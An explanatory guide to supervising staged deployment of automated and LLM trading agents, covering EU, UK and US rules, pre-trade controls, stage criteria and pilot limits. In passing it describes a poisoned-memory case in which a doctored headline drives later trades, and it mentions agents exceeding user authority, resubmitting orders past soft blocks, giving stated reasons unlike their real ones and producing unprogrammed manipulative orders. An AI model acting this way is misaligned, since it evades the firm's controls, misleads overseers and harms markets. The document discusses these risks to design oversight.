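# Supervised deployment of trading agents: deciding whether an automated trading system may move to the next stage

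## What is being decided, and by whom

Automated trading is the buying and selling of financial instruments by software that decides some or all of what to trade, when, at what price and in what quantity. A trading agent is any software that does this. It may follow rules a programmer wrote, or apply a statistical model fitted to past prices. In recent designs, it may pass prices and news to a large language model (an LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and act on the answer.

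Careful firms increase a trading agent's exposure in steps. Before each step, a supervisor decides whether the agent is ready, and answers for that decision afterwards. Suppose an LLM agent has finished a period of paper trading, in which it ran on live market data but its orders went to a simulator. Its developers now want a pilot with $100,000 of the firm's money. The supervisor has to approve or refuse the pilot, mostly on evidence that other people produced.

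### From data to an order

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, often with a limit on the price. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides the way an LLM agent produces an order into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. The agent takes in prices, news or charts and retrieves notes from earlier sessions. It uses these to choose an action, such as enlarging a holding, and turns the action into orders of a particular size and timing. The outcome of the trade then becomes new input. A simple fixed-rule algorithm follows a much shorter process. For example, it might buy whenever a short-term average price rises above a long-term one, without using news or notes.

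The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, treats software as a trading algorithm if it determines any one parameter of an order. These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The classification applies even if a trader approves each order before it is sent, because the computer has still set the parameters. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is not a trading algorithm, provided that no algorithm handles the execution either. An LLM "assistant" that proposes a price and a quantity for one-click approval therefore counts as a trading algorithm.

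The order next goes through pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block it before it reaches the market. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, describes similar checks at the trading firm, the broker and the exchange, each with a different purpose. For example, the trading firm sets a maximum order size based on the risk it will tolerate, the broker sets one based on a review of that customer, and the exchange sets one to protect the market from orders too large for it to absorb. Other controls cap the position an agent can build in a day, or reject orders priced too far from the current price.

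A firm's own limit can fail along with the agent if it exists only in the agent's code or in the written instructions to its language model. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It reports that many ran their checks on an internal server, so that an order in breach could not leave the firm's gateway. Execution software often splits a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, so a parent ten times too big can pass the checks as a series of children that each look normal. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent, to each child and to the running total.

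The order goes from the gateway to a broker, unless the firm has direct access to the exchange. FINRA's *How Online Stock Trading Works*, a guide from the body that oversees American brokerage firms, follows a purchase of 25 shares. The broker checks that the order complies with the law and its own policies, then either executes it or sends it to an exchange, an alternative trading system or a wholesale dealer. The order may fill only in part or not at all. *Executing an Order*, from the SEC, the US securities regulator, warns investors that the price when the order arrives can differ slightly or greatly from the one on their screen. A paper-trading simulator has to estimate both the fills and the price changes. After execution, a confirmation comes back, and a clearing firm has one business day to match the two sides' records and settle the trade.

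Alongside this path, a kill switch can cancel all open orders at once and stop new ones. FIA regards it as a last resort, for when the other controls have failed or cannot be used.

### Three kinds of system

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind much of the established oversight of trading software: that the logic is written down and a reviewer can inspect it, that a validated version does the same thing on the same inputs until someone makes a controlled change, and that the system's only state is the firm's book of positions, which staff reconcile every day. The table compares the three kinds of system against these assumptions.

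| Kind of system | Can a reviewer read the logic? | Same input, same output? | Memory of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule algorithm | Yes, in the code | Yes, unless the code draws random numbers | Little beyond positions and open orders |
| Trained statistical model | In part: the code is readable, but the fitted numbers may explain little | Usually, while the version stays frozen | Usually none between retrainings |
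| LLM agent | No: it offers reasons in prose, which may not be the real ones | Not reliably | Often: notes and beliefs that persist across sessions |

A statistical model that combines hundreds of inputs may be nearly impossible to understand by reading it, but a reviewer can run it thousands of times and map how it behaves, so testing makes up for much of what reading can't show. An LLM agent is also hard to understand by reading, and it is harder to test. It may act differently the next time it gets the same input, and if the firm rents the model from a vendor, an update can change it after the test. The agent's fluent explanations can make it seem easier to understand than the statistical model. Ren and colleagues rank those explanations lowest as evidence, below the internal logs and well below records from a broker or exchange, because a stated reason can differ from what produced the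 trade.

Memory is the property that firms used to conventional algorithms are most likely to overlook. Ren and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional trade in Nvidia shares. On Day 1 the agent reads a doctored headline about an upgrade and stores a favourable view of the company in its memory. That view leads it to buy 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5, and nobody investigates until the position loses money on Day 9. A reviewer who examined only the news and prices that arrived on Day 5 could find nothing wrong with them. Memory also complicates the invented pilot request, because an agent that carries its paper-trading memory into the pilot may behave differently from one that starts empty. The supervisor needs to know which of the two needs approval.

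These categories mix in practice. For example, an LLM may choose the trade while a fixed-rule algorithm splits and times the orders. The supervisor then has to judge the combination.

### The stages and the stage decision

Deployment has four stages of increasing exposure. In an offline test, the agent runs on stored data. In paper trading, it uses live data, but its orders are still simulated. In a pilot, it trades real money under limits small enough that the firm could accept the worst plausible loss. The final stage is full live trading. At the end of a stage, the supervisor compares the results with criteria the firm fixed beforehand and records a stage decision of "advance" or "do not advance". A decision of "do not advance" can mean repeating the stage, going back to an earlier one or retiring the agent.

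The decision has two outcomes, yes or no. A provisional yes is not an option because it would leave the agent trading at the higher exposure while somebody is still looking for the missing evidence. If the evidence is worth having, the agent can wait for it at the lower stage.

Similar staging is already normal for conventional algorithms. The firms that the FCA reviewed released theirs slowly and in phases, with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. When a well-established algorithm entered a new market, many firms reviewed it as they would a new one. Documentation was less consistent. Some firms documented every stage and could show which senior staff had approved it, while others had no formal deployment procedure.

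### Who builds, who checks and who signs

Financial firms commonly divide responsibility for a model among three "lines of defence". For a trading agent, the first line is the developer who writes and tests the software and the trader who runs it and answers for its profits and losses. The second line is independent of the trading desk. It consists of risk staff, who validate and stress-test the agent, and compliance staff, who assess whether its behaviour could break market rules. Internal audit, the third line, later checks whether the first two did their work. The supervisor, the senior person who signs the stage decision, relies on all three. At some of the firms in the FCA review, a senior manager in a formally designated role had to approve every change to an algorithm, however small.

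Regulators assume a similar division. ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set the pre-trade controls together, with technical support, and says traders should not be able to override a hard limit on their own. FIA, an industry association, also recommends that staff independent of trading manage position limits whenever possible.

The usual argument for this independence is that a developer whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason to read the results generously. Honest developers also need an independent reviewer, because their assumptions shape both the agent and its tests. A developer who never considered that a data feed might freeze while still appearing live will probably build an agent that mishandles a frozen feed and a test suite that doesn't include one.

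Reviewers who are independent of the developers tend to know less about the algorithms. The FCA found that compliance staff at some firms understood the algorithms well and challenged the developers hard, while staff at others knew too little to challenge them much. Approval from staff who can't effectively challenge the developers adds little scrutiny.

Very small firms cannot staff three lines, and some are trying to fill the gaps with software. *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), profiles Bracket22, where Brian Kelly trades only his own money with the help of four AI agents. One of them, Doocy, attacks the others' investment theses, and Kelly makes the final decision. The article points out that agents with different roles can still share a blind spot if they run on similar models and data. For the same reason, having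 a second LLM review the first is a useful extra test but a poor substitute for review by an independent person.

### Two ways to be wrong

A supervisor can advance a bad agent or hold back a good one. The costs of these errors differ, and the difference determines how much evidence a "yes" should require. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is bad, *L* the cost of advancing a bad agent and *G* the gain the firm forgoes by holding back a good one. On average, advancing pays when

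*pL* < (1 − *p*)*G*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*L* + *G*).

If *L* is nine times *G*, the supervisor should advance the agent only when the chance that it is bad is below one in ten. If *L* and *G* are equal, the chance need only be below one in two. Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but the formula shows whether a higher value of each counts for or against advancing.

For an agent about to handle large sums, *L* will usually be much the larger of the two. Holding back a good agent loses some weeks of profit, and the agent can be reconsidered when there is more evidence. But a bad agent can do its damage very quickly. In 2012, a faulty software release cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Some of the damage also falls on other people because, as ESMA notes, erroneous orders endanger orderly trading in the market as well as the firm that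 sent them.

The imbalance does not always hold. Some trading opportunities last only weeks, so a delay can lose most of their value. If the new agent is meant to replace a worse one, holding it back also keeps the worse one running.

A pilot reduces *L*. If the account holds $100,000 and controls stop the agent from borrowing or selling short, direct trading losses cannot exceed roughly that amount. Evidence too thin for full live trading may therefore be enough for a pilot. However, a manipulative order breaks the rules at any size, so a pilot's small size justifies tolerating doubt about the agent's profitability much more than doubt about its conduct.

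The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. When a bad agent goes live, the loss can be traced to a date and to the person who approved it, but holding back a good agent leaves no comparable record. A supervisor who is blamed only for losses will tend to refuse too often, while a desk that is paid bonuses only on profits will push for too many approvals.

### How far firms have gone

By late 2026 financial firms were using LLM agents widely for research and office work, but there was little public evidence of firms letting them trade unaided. The best count comes from ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey with 728 responses from the third quarter of 2025. Firms reported 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, together under 2%. The published results do not show how many of those thirteen involved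 a language model. About 17% of all uses were agentic, mostly for internal purposes, and firms classed 5% as having a "human out of the loop".

Those figures probably understate what the biggest traders do. A third of respondents had ten employees or fewer, and 319 of the responses came from Portugal and Malta, compared with eight from the Netherlands, home to several of Europe's largest electronic trading firms. The survey is also more than a year old, a long time in this field.

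More recent reports from large banks describe agents that stop short of making the investment decision. According to Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, agents at UBS can execute trades once a financial adviser approves them, while Morgan Stanley says its agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. JPMorgan described eight agents that go further and shift money between asset classes. The best of them beat a standard stock-and-bond portfolio by 0.7 percentage points a year, but this was in backtests, which replay historical data. Almazora also cites a KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were piloting AI agents of any kind, including those that vet new clients.

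Loose definitions of "agent" inflate adoption figures. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, therefore advise some skepticism about claims of adoption. Graham (2026), in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?*, finds that agentic features are becoming common in capital markets workflow tools, where a firm can acquire an "agent" through a routine software upgrade.

Practitioners disagree about what comes next, though less than the headlines suggest. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) supports using agents to help human managers analyse investments and risks at scale, which is compatible with a person making every trade. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026), human traders pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders had a stake in the question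 because agents could replace them. Their point about relationships carries less weight in markets where orders already pass between machines, but a supervisor can test for rogue behaviour before an agent trades with real money.

*People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (Small, 2026) reports that AI agents are already managing real money for some private investors, who have no risk department to consult.

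## What regulators require before a trading system goes live

Unlike those private investors, an investment firm in the EU or the UK must follow detailed rules before its software may trade. Most of them are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017). The industry calls it RTS 6 because it is one of the regulatory technical standards that add detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. It is binding, and the UK kept its own copy after leaving the EU. The United States has no single equivalent. American brokers must follow the SEC's market-access rule and FINRA's general supervision rule, which are also binding but much less specific about testing.

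Regulators also publish guidance on how they expect firms to meet the rules. It includes ESMA's 2026 briefing, the FCA's 2025 review, FINRA's notices and the Federal Reserve's letters on models at banks. Departing from guidance is not in itself a breach, but a firm that does so should be ready to explain how it still met the underlying rule.

RTS 6 requires a person to authorise each launch but sets almost no thresholds that a system must meet. The firm decides how long a test lasts, which results are good enough and how much the agent may lose.

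### From written methods to the first order

RTS 6 starts before any test has run. Under Article 5, a firm must first set out its methods for developing and testing algorithms, including who is responsible for what and how approval works. The methods have to ensure that the algorithm

- does not behave in an unintended manner;
- complies with the firm's own obligations under RTS 6;
- complies with the rules and systems of the trading venues it uses;
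- does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets and lets staff switch it off when necessary.

None of these aims concerns profit. They are also absolute, and no finite test can prove that an algorithm will never do something unintended. But a firm can write down the intended behaviour and look hard for departures from it. The code and specification of a fixed-rule algorithm already contain most of that description. The developers of an LLM agent have to write it separately, because an instruction such as "manage risk prudently" is too vague to show exactly what was intended.

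The supervisor, a person designated by senior management, must then authorise the deployment. Substantial updates need the same authorisation. Article 5 does not require the supervisor to be independent of the trading desk, although Article 1 requires a general separation between trading desks and risk and compliance staff. If the firm in the invented example were in the EU or the UK, its LLM agent would probably have needed no formal authorisation to begin paper trading, since its orders never reached a market. It would need authorisation for the $100,000 pilot.

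Some algorithms are exempt from most of Article 5. The European Commission exempts an algorithm from the testing requirements only if it does nothing but make investment decisions and people carry out its orders by non-automated means. An LLM that recommends a share to a trader, who then telephones a broker, would qualify. The same LLM would not qualify if it passed its choice to a conventional execution algorithm, even though only the execution algorithm would interact with the market.

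Article 6 requires conformance testing, in which the firm shows that its algorithm interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic (the rules for pairing buy and sell orders) and correctly processes the venue's data. The firm must test before each deployment or material update, and again when the venue makes a material change to its own systems. A firm that reaches the market through a broker's direct connection tests against the broker's system instead. Because the test covers only communication with the venue, an agent that sends poorly chosen orders in the correct format will still pass.

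Most of the remaining tests must take place away from the live trading set-up, which Article 7 calls the production environment. It includes the trading software, market data, order routing, risk controls and the databases they depend on. Paper trading needs some care because it uses live prices. An agent that reads its own copy of the price feed and writes to its own database should meet the requirement. If it shares a database or a risk server with live algorithms, it probably does not, and it could interfere with them. The firm may use a test environment that belongs to a venue or a vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the testing.

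A pilot takes place in production, so before it starts the firm needs evidence on whether the agent behaves as intended and whether it might disrupt a market.

Before deployment, Article 8 requires the firm to set four kinds of limit:

- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades;
- the price, value and number of its orders;
- the positions its strategy may hold;
- the number of venues to which it sends orders.

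Under the regulation's introductory recitals, these limits should be "cautious" and monitoring should be closer while they apply. The same goes for an algorithm that has already run successfully elsewhere and is entering a new venue. Article 8 gives no figures. In the invented example, the $100,000 budget would not satisfy Article 8 by itself, because the agent could still send and cancel thousands of orders across many shares and several venues. The supervisor therefore needs to see limits on orders, shares and venues as well.

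### Yearly validation and permanent controls

Once a firm is trading, Article 9 requires it to assess and validate its algorithms, governance, business continuity plans and overall compliance every year. The risk management function writes a validation report, the internal audit function checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies identified in the report.

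The yearly assessment includes the stress tests in Article 10 of RTS 6. The firm must run its systems at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and at twice its highest trading volume in that period. A firm that handled four million messages on its busiest day might test with eight million. However, the article does not specify whether the peak is measured per day, minute or second. A system that copes with eight million messages spread over a day could still fail if many of them arrived within a few seconds.

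The doubled-peak test shows whether the firm's systems can keep up, but it shows little about the quality of an agent's decisions. Because the peak comes from the firm's own history, a firm that has traded very little faces a very easy test. ESMA regards the message test as relatively straightforward but accepts that the volume test is harder, because it covers the full cycle from generating an order to processing the completed trade. ESMA asks for reasonable assurance that the systems would cope. For an LLM agent, the full cycle includes the call to the language model. If a vendor limits the firm's requests per minute, the firm may reach that limit long before its own servers reach capacity.

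Article 12 requires a kill switch ("kill functionality"). The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its orders at any or all venues, so it has to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The article covers only cancelling orders, so the firm still holds whatever the agent has already bought. A separate article on business continuity requires a plan for managing those positions.

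Article 15 requires pre-trade controls, including limits on an order's price (price collars), size and value, and on the number of messages the firm sends to the market. Another control, the execution throttle, counts how often a strategy has run. Once the count reaches a limit the firm set in advance, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This could stop an agent that keeps sending the same order because it missed the first order's confirmation.

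The firm must also set overall limits on market and credit risk. Article 15 requires it to consider factors including how long it has traded by algorithm and how much it relies on outside vendors. Both factors give a newcomer whose agent runs on a vendor's language model reason to set strict limits. If a control blocks an order, the firm may override the control only for that specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it.

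These requirements have changed little since 2017. The current UK text, the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), has a new version of Article 9, dated 23 October 2025. The new version refers to UK law and the FCA's handbook where the original referred to EU law, but it keeps the same yearly cycle, assessment contents, and roles for risk, audit and senior management. For the EU, ESMA's February 2026 briefing still describes Article 9 in its original terms.

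### Why there are so few pass marks

RTS 6 sets no minimum test period, maximum loss or acceptable error rate. Instead, it repeatedly requires firms to consider the "nature, scale and complexity" of their business. A good argument for this approach is that a market maker that quotes thousands of prices a second and an agent that trades twice a week pose different dangers, so any single threshold would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. A fixed number would also go out of date and give developers an incentive to build systems that only just met it.

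A firm with weak standards can comply with RTS 6 on paper by writing a method, running an undemanding test and obtaining a signature from the right person. A regulator could object that the method failed to ensure the results that Article 5 requires, but most likely only after something had gone wrong. In practice, the rigor of the assessment therefore depends mostly on the acceptance criteria the firm sets for itself, and a supervisor learns little about an agent by asking only whether it "passed RTS 6".

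### ESMA's reading of the rules

A flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022 led to ESMA's briefing. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators jointly examined firms' pre-trade controls and found that most firms had them, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA (2026) described the briefing as a non-binding tool to help national regulators take a consistent approach, and regulators that depart from it do not have to explain why.

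RTS 6 requires firms to test their trading strategies but does not define a strategy. A firm could therefore treat its trading across many instruments and venues as one strategy, or claim to have thousands. ESMA's briefing defines a strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective through one or more algorithms. It must produce observable trading behaviour, and the firm must be able to test it and distinguish it from other strategies. One LLM agent can pursue several objectives. If a firm instructs it to quote prices to other traders on quiet days and follow price trends on busy ones, the agent appears to have two strategies under this definition, each of which needs its own tests. An agent that is free to choose its own objectives would be hard to fit into the definition.

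ESMA says a firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with RTS 6. The firm's contract with the supplier must give it enough information to show a regulator that it complies. The firm should also be able to suspend or end trading by an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. If the firm can't meet a technical requirement itself, ESMA allows the supplier to commit to it by contract, but the firm remains responsible.

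This arrangement suits a specialist supplier of execution algorithms better than a provider of general-purpose language models. Most of the provider's customers do not trade, so it has little reason to promise that its product complies with RTS 6. A firm that rents the model will probably have to compensate by running its own tests and keeping the agent's stop controls on its own systems.

A broker can also be responsible for an agent it did not build. Under direct electronic access, a client sends orders to a venue using the broker's trading code. If the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II, the broker alone is responsible for the client's compliance. A private company that connects an LLM agent this way should expect questions about how it tested the agent.

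ESMA also divides the controls on individual orders into hard blocks, which are mandatory, and soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit. A control that the trading desk can override, or get round by splitting the order into smaller pieces, is not a hard block, even if the firm calls it one. A soft block is a warning with a lower threshold. The trader can dismiss it, preferably only by a deliberate step such as re-entering the order details.

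Soft blocks are designed for a person who will read the warning. If an LLM agent receives it, the agent may resubmit the order, and re-entering the details takes software no effort. A firm could instead send the warnings to the staff who monitor the agent and hold the order until one of them responds. ESMA already recommends warning monitoring staff as well as the trader.

The briefing's guidance on setting these limits mentions generative AI directly. Under this guidance, firms should consider the full range of signals that could drive their orders, including whether the technology behind them is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. They should document how they chose each limit and support the choice with quantitative data. For an LLM agent, this is an argument for basing limits on the largest order the agent could produce, since testing may not reveal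 it.

ESMA's position on explainability goes further than the binding rules in RTS 6, which require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions, but it doesn't specify how detailed the explanation has to be. A firm can describe what information an LLM agent receives, what it may do and which controls apply to it, but usually can't show why the model chose one share over another. A regulator that required explanations of that kind would rule out most LLM agents.

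The EU's AI Act adds few requirements before a trading system goes live. It places the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, whose providers must complete a conformity assessment before putting a system on the market. According to ESMA, algorithmic trading is not currently one of those uses, although the list is subject to annual review. An AI system that interacts directly with the public may have to meet transparency requirements, but these would rarely affect an agent that trades a firm's own money.

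### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's August 2025 review gives some idea of how firms apply RTS 6. The FCA read the ten firms' yearly assessments, then requested data and met the firms to discuss particular areas. It found that the assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, but some still left out whole topics, such as outsourced technology or the training of compliance staff, and others relied on outdated policies.

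Most firms carried out the conformance tests that Article 6 requires, and some ran many more than the venue asked for. Others had defined their procedures poorly, which sometimes led to poor records. Simulation testing, in which a firm runs an algorithm in an artificial market, varied more. Some firms invented stressful scenarios, some replayed real periods of market stress, and some did both. The best firms quickly added new periods of stress to their test data. Weaker firms ran simulations that were too simple or covered too few market conditions, and some firms ran tests without a formal policy.

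Some firms also tested mainly whether an algorithm worked, and relied largely on post-trade surveillance to detect misconduct. The FCA wants firms to consider conduct throughout development and testing. This is more urgent for an LLM agent than for a simple algorithm, because the agent can produce a manipulative pattern of orders that nobody programmed, so a reviewer who reads the code may find nothing wrong.

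Firms that used third-party algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed the algorithms. To address this, ESMA insists that firms take full responsibility. Even good supplier tests can't cover a firm's own limits, data and combination of strategies.

Firms were generally stronger on approval. Most had a documented procedure that made clear who was accountable for development, testing and deployment, and many required several departments to approve an algorithm. Many firms also kept a detailed inventory of what each algorithm was meant to do, who owned it, who could operate it and where it traded. These entries give supervisors the statement of intended behaviour they need to apply Article 5. A few inventories did not list who was allowed to operate the algorithm, and some firms gave their boards no information about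 deployments.

These findings come from only ten firms, and the FCA mostly reports them as "some" or "many", so they can't show how common each weakness is across the industry. The FCA also doesn't mention AI in them. The consequences for the firms seem to have been mild. The FCA said in its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had asked two of the ten for attestations, which are formal confirmations that a firm is making the required progress. It had sent no further data requests by September 2025.

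### The American rules

In the United States, the closest counterpart to Article 15 is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to an exchange or give their customers access. These firms must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders. Each firm must generally have direct and exclusive control over these checks. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital after the 2012 loss, and Knight paid $12 million.

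Rule 15c3-5 covers the controls around a trading system and contains no procedure for approving the system itself. An investment fund that sends its orders through a broker is not directly subject to the rule. If the invented agent belonged to such a fund, the broker's limits would apply to its orders, but the rule would not require anyone at the fund to authorise the pilot.

FINRA's broader Rule 3110 requires each member firm to have a system of supervision, including written procedures, that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. Regulatory Notice 15-09, from 2015, applies this duty to algorithmic trading. It recommends that firms assess a strategy's risks, test code before using it and keep a development process that includes a review of test results and suitable approvals. These practices are only recommended for US brokers, whereas European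 firms must comply with Articles 5 to 8.

In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. FINRA's 2026 oversight report warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and that a long chain of automated steps can be hard to trace. The report suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. Both documents are guidance, and neither sets a threshold for going live.

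Banks also have guidance on the models they use. From 2011 the main text was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7, which called for "effective challenge", a critical review by people with the knowledge and standing to get a model changed. SR 26-2 replaced it in April 2026 and does not cover agentic AI, but a bank can still sensibly apply the older principles to an LLM trading agent.

### The CFTC's forum on agentic finance

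The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures and other derivatives, has begun to consider whether agents need their own rules. Corso (2026) reported in May, in *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, that the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, was considering regulating how exchanges and other regulated companies use AI. *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* describes Selig as reluctant to stifle innovation but convinced that algorithms for trading or advice will need guardrails.

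In September, CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables. The first, on artificial intelligence and agentic finance, took place on 28 October. Its agenda had two sessions, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). One was about how very advanced AI might change trading, price formation and risk management in derivatives markets, and the other was about agents that carry out transactions for market participants. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) adds that the session on agents was to consider whether the CFTC's existing framework applies to such transactions, and that the agenda proposed no new rule.

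Selig's keynote focused on accountability. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Selig imagined a household appliance that earns returns on cryptocurrency and puts them towards groceries. Selig asked whether the developer would have to register with the CFTC, who would be responsible for what the agent did, and how a regulator would identify the customer behind its trades. Current rules, Selig said, assume regulators can identify each participant and its role. Selig also warned that agents might make unexpected choices when markets shift, and that agents built on similar models might all trade the same way at once. But Selig thought agents could give small traders and businesses risk management that only institutions have now. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig promised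 a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views.

Correlated trading is the hardest of these risks for a single firm to test, because a supervisor can examine how one agent behaves under stress but usually cannot know how many competitors run agents on the same model. The questions about identity are easier for an investment firm to answer than for the owner of Selig's appliance, because Article 12 already requires firms in the EU and the UK to know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is behind every order they send.

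## Dividing deployment into stages and writing the criteria for leaving each

Because RTS 6 contains few pass marks, a firm has to write its own. It must decide what each stage is for, how much the agent may trade, how long the stage lasts and which results would let the agent move on. A criterion is useful only if the stage can produce evidence of whether the agent meets it. Every stage leaves some questions open, however well the agent performs.

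### What each stage can show

Offline tests cost little, and developers can repeat them after every change to the code. Developers can also put an agent through a frozen data feed or a market crash whenever they choose, whereas no later stage lets them produce a crash on demand.

Offline results are weaker evidence of profit because they depend on what the developers assumed about costs and fills. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, only 47 had studies that reported transaction costs, and only 50 had studies that kept earlier and later data properly apart. An LLM may also appear to predict events in the test period that it remembers from its training.

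If developers try many ideas on the same data, some will look good by luck. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code tests them on three successive periods of data. One rule sold options on QQQ, a fund that tracks large US technology companies. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by the variability of returns, was very high in the first two periods, at 2.94 and 3.34. In the third period, which the system could open only once, the ratio fell to 0.26.

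Paper trading removes the hindsight that can affect a backtest. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes an LLM system that ran for 102 trading days in a $100,000 paper account. The system recorded every decision before anyone knew the outcome, and the prices, timing and order rejections were real. Paper trading also shows whether the software can run for weeks and stay within its limits. *AllPath* (2026), which describes another LLM agent on a paper account, reports a range of incidents that no backtest could have revealed.

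A simulator has to estimate how the market would have handled the agent's orders. *Paper Trading*, the US broker Alpaca's guide to its simulator, lists what the simulator leaves out, including an order's effect on the price, delays in reaching the market and the order's place in the queue. The simulator can also fill an order much larger than the quantity on offer. Interactive Brokers, another US broker, simulates fills from only the best quoted prices and does not support some order types.

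In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two large groups of LLM agents trading cryptocurrencies. Most accounts in the second group made only simulated trades. The simulator charged nothing for slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price obtained. It also closed out failing leveraged positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have.

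How much such gaps matter depends on the agent. An order for $2,000 of shares in a large US company will hardly move the price, so it matters little if the simulator ignores market impact. But if the agent places limit orders and waits for them to fill, a simulator that doesn't model the queue of orders at each price could make its results look much better than they would be in the market.

A pilot supplies real fills, fees and broker statements. Alpaca suggests that even small amounts of real money can reveal problems its simulator misses. But a pilot can't show how the market would respond to orders fifty times larger, and one lasting a few weeks will rarely include a crisis.

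Full live trading shows how the agent performs at full size and, over years, as markets change, but the firm bears the full losses from any problems it discovers. Because no later stage exists, the criteria for this stage specify when the firm should return the agent to an earlier one or retire it.

### Choosing limits and a length

Exposure limits should start from the loss the firm could accept. In the invented example, the LLM agent trades 20 large US shares and sends about 40 orders a day. After 60 trading days of paper trading, its developers request a pilot with these limits:

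- $100,000 of positions;
- $2,000 an order;
- 60 orders a day;
- one trading venue;
- a halt to trading after a loss of $1,000 in a day.

These limits, together with a price collar and a rule restricting the agent to those 20 shares, would cover the kinds that Article 8 of RTS 6 requires.

Sixty orders of $2,000 come to $120,000 a day. If a malfunctioning agent bought and sold pointlessly all day and lost 0.1% on each order, it would lose $120, so runaway trading is a small danger here compared with a fall in the value of its holdings. The daily loss stop protects only partly against such a fall, because it can't act while the market is closed. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 12% on one day in March 2020. If the agent's shares opened that much lower, a fully invested pilot would lose about $12,000 before the stop could act. A firm that could not accept this loss should reduce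 the pilot's $100,000, since a tighter daily stop would not help.

Limits can also interfere with each other. The agent needs 50 orders to build a $100,000 position and another 50 to sell it. If it bought everything in one day, the cap of 60 would leave only ten orders for selling. The firm should exempt orders that reduce a position from the cap, or have staff ready to sell by hand. The firm also has to decide whether the daily stop sells the agent's holdings or only blocks new purchases.

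The length of a stage should depend on what the firm hopes to observe. Suppose a fault appears on a fraction *p* of days, independently of what happened the day before. The chance that a stage of *n* days misses it completely is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a fault that appears on one day in 20, a 7-day stage has a 70% chance of missing it, a 14-day stage 49% and a 60-day stage 5%. For a fault that appears about once a year, a stage of 60 trading days has a nearly 80% chance of missing it. Waiting for rare faults takes too long, so developers have to provoke them in offline tests.

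The length of the stage also matters, because a high number of trades can't replace variety in the conditions the agent faces. Sixty trading days is almost a full quarter, so nearly all of the 20 companies should publish results once while the agent is running. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, analysed 2,627 trades by four AI agents that their own company, Hygentra, runs. The trades covered 208 days, but the market was highly volatile on only 34 of them.

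### When a stage may be skipped

One good reason to skip a stage is that the firm already has the evidence the stage would produce. A firm that returns to a version it approved last month, in the same market and with the same data feed, may not need another 60 days of paper trading. This argument is weaker if the firm has added new instruments, replaced the data feed or retrained the model. ESMA includes all three among the changes after which firms should consider retesting.

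Another good reason to skip a test is that no result could change the decision. When several chart-based trading rules had already failed in the second period of data, Zhang left the third unread, since reading it would only have used up clean data. Similarly, an agent that has failed its offline test should not begin paper trading just to see how it does.

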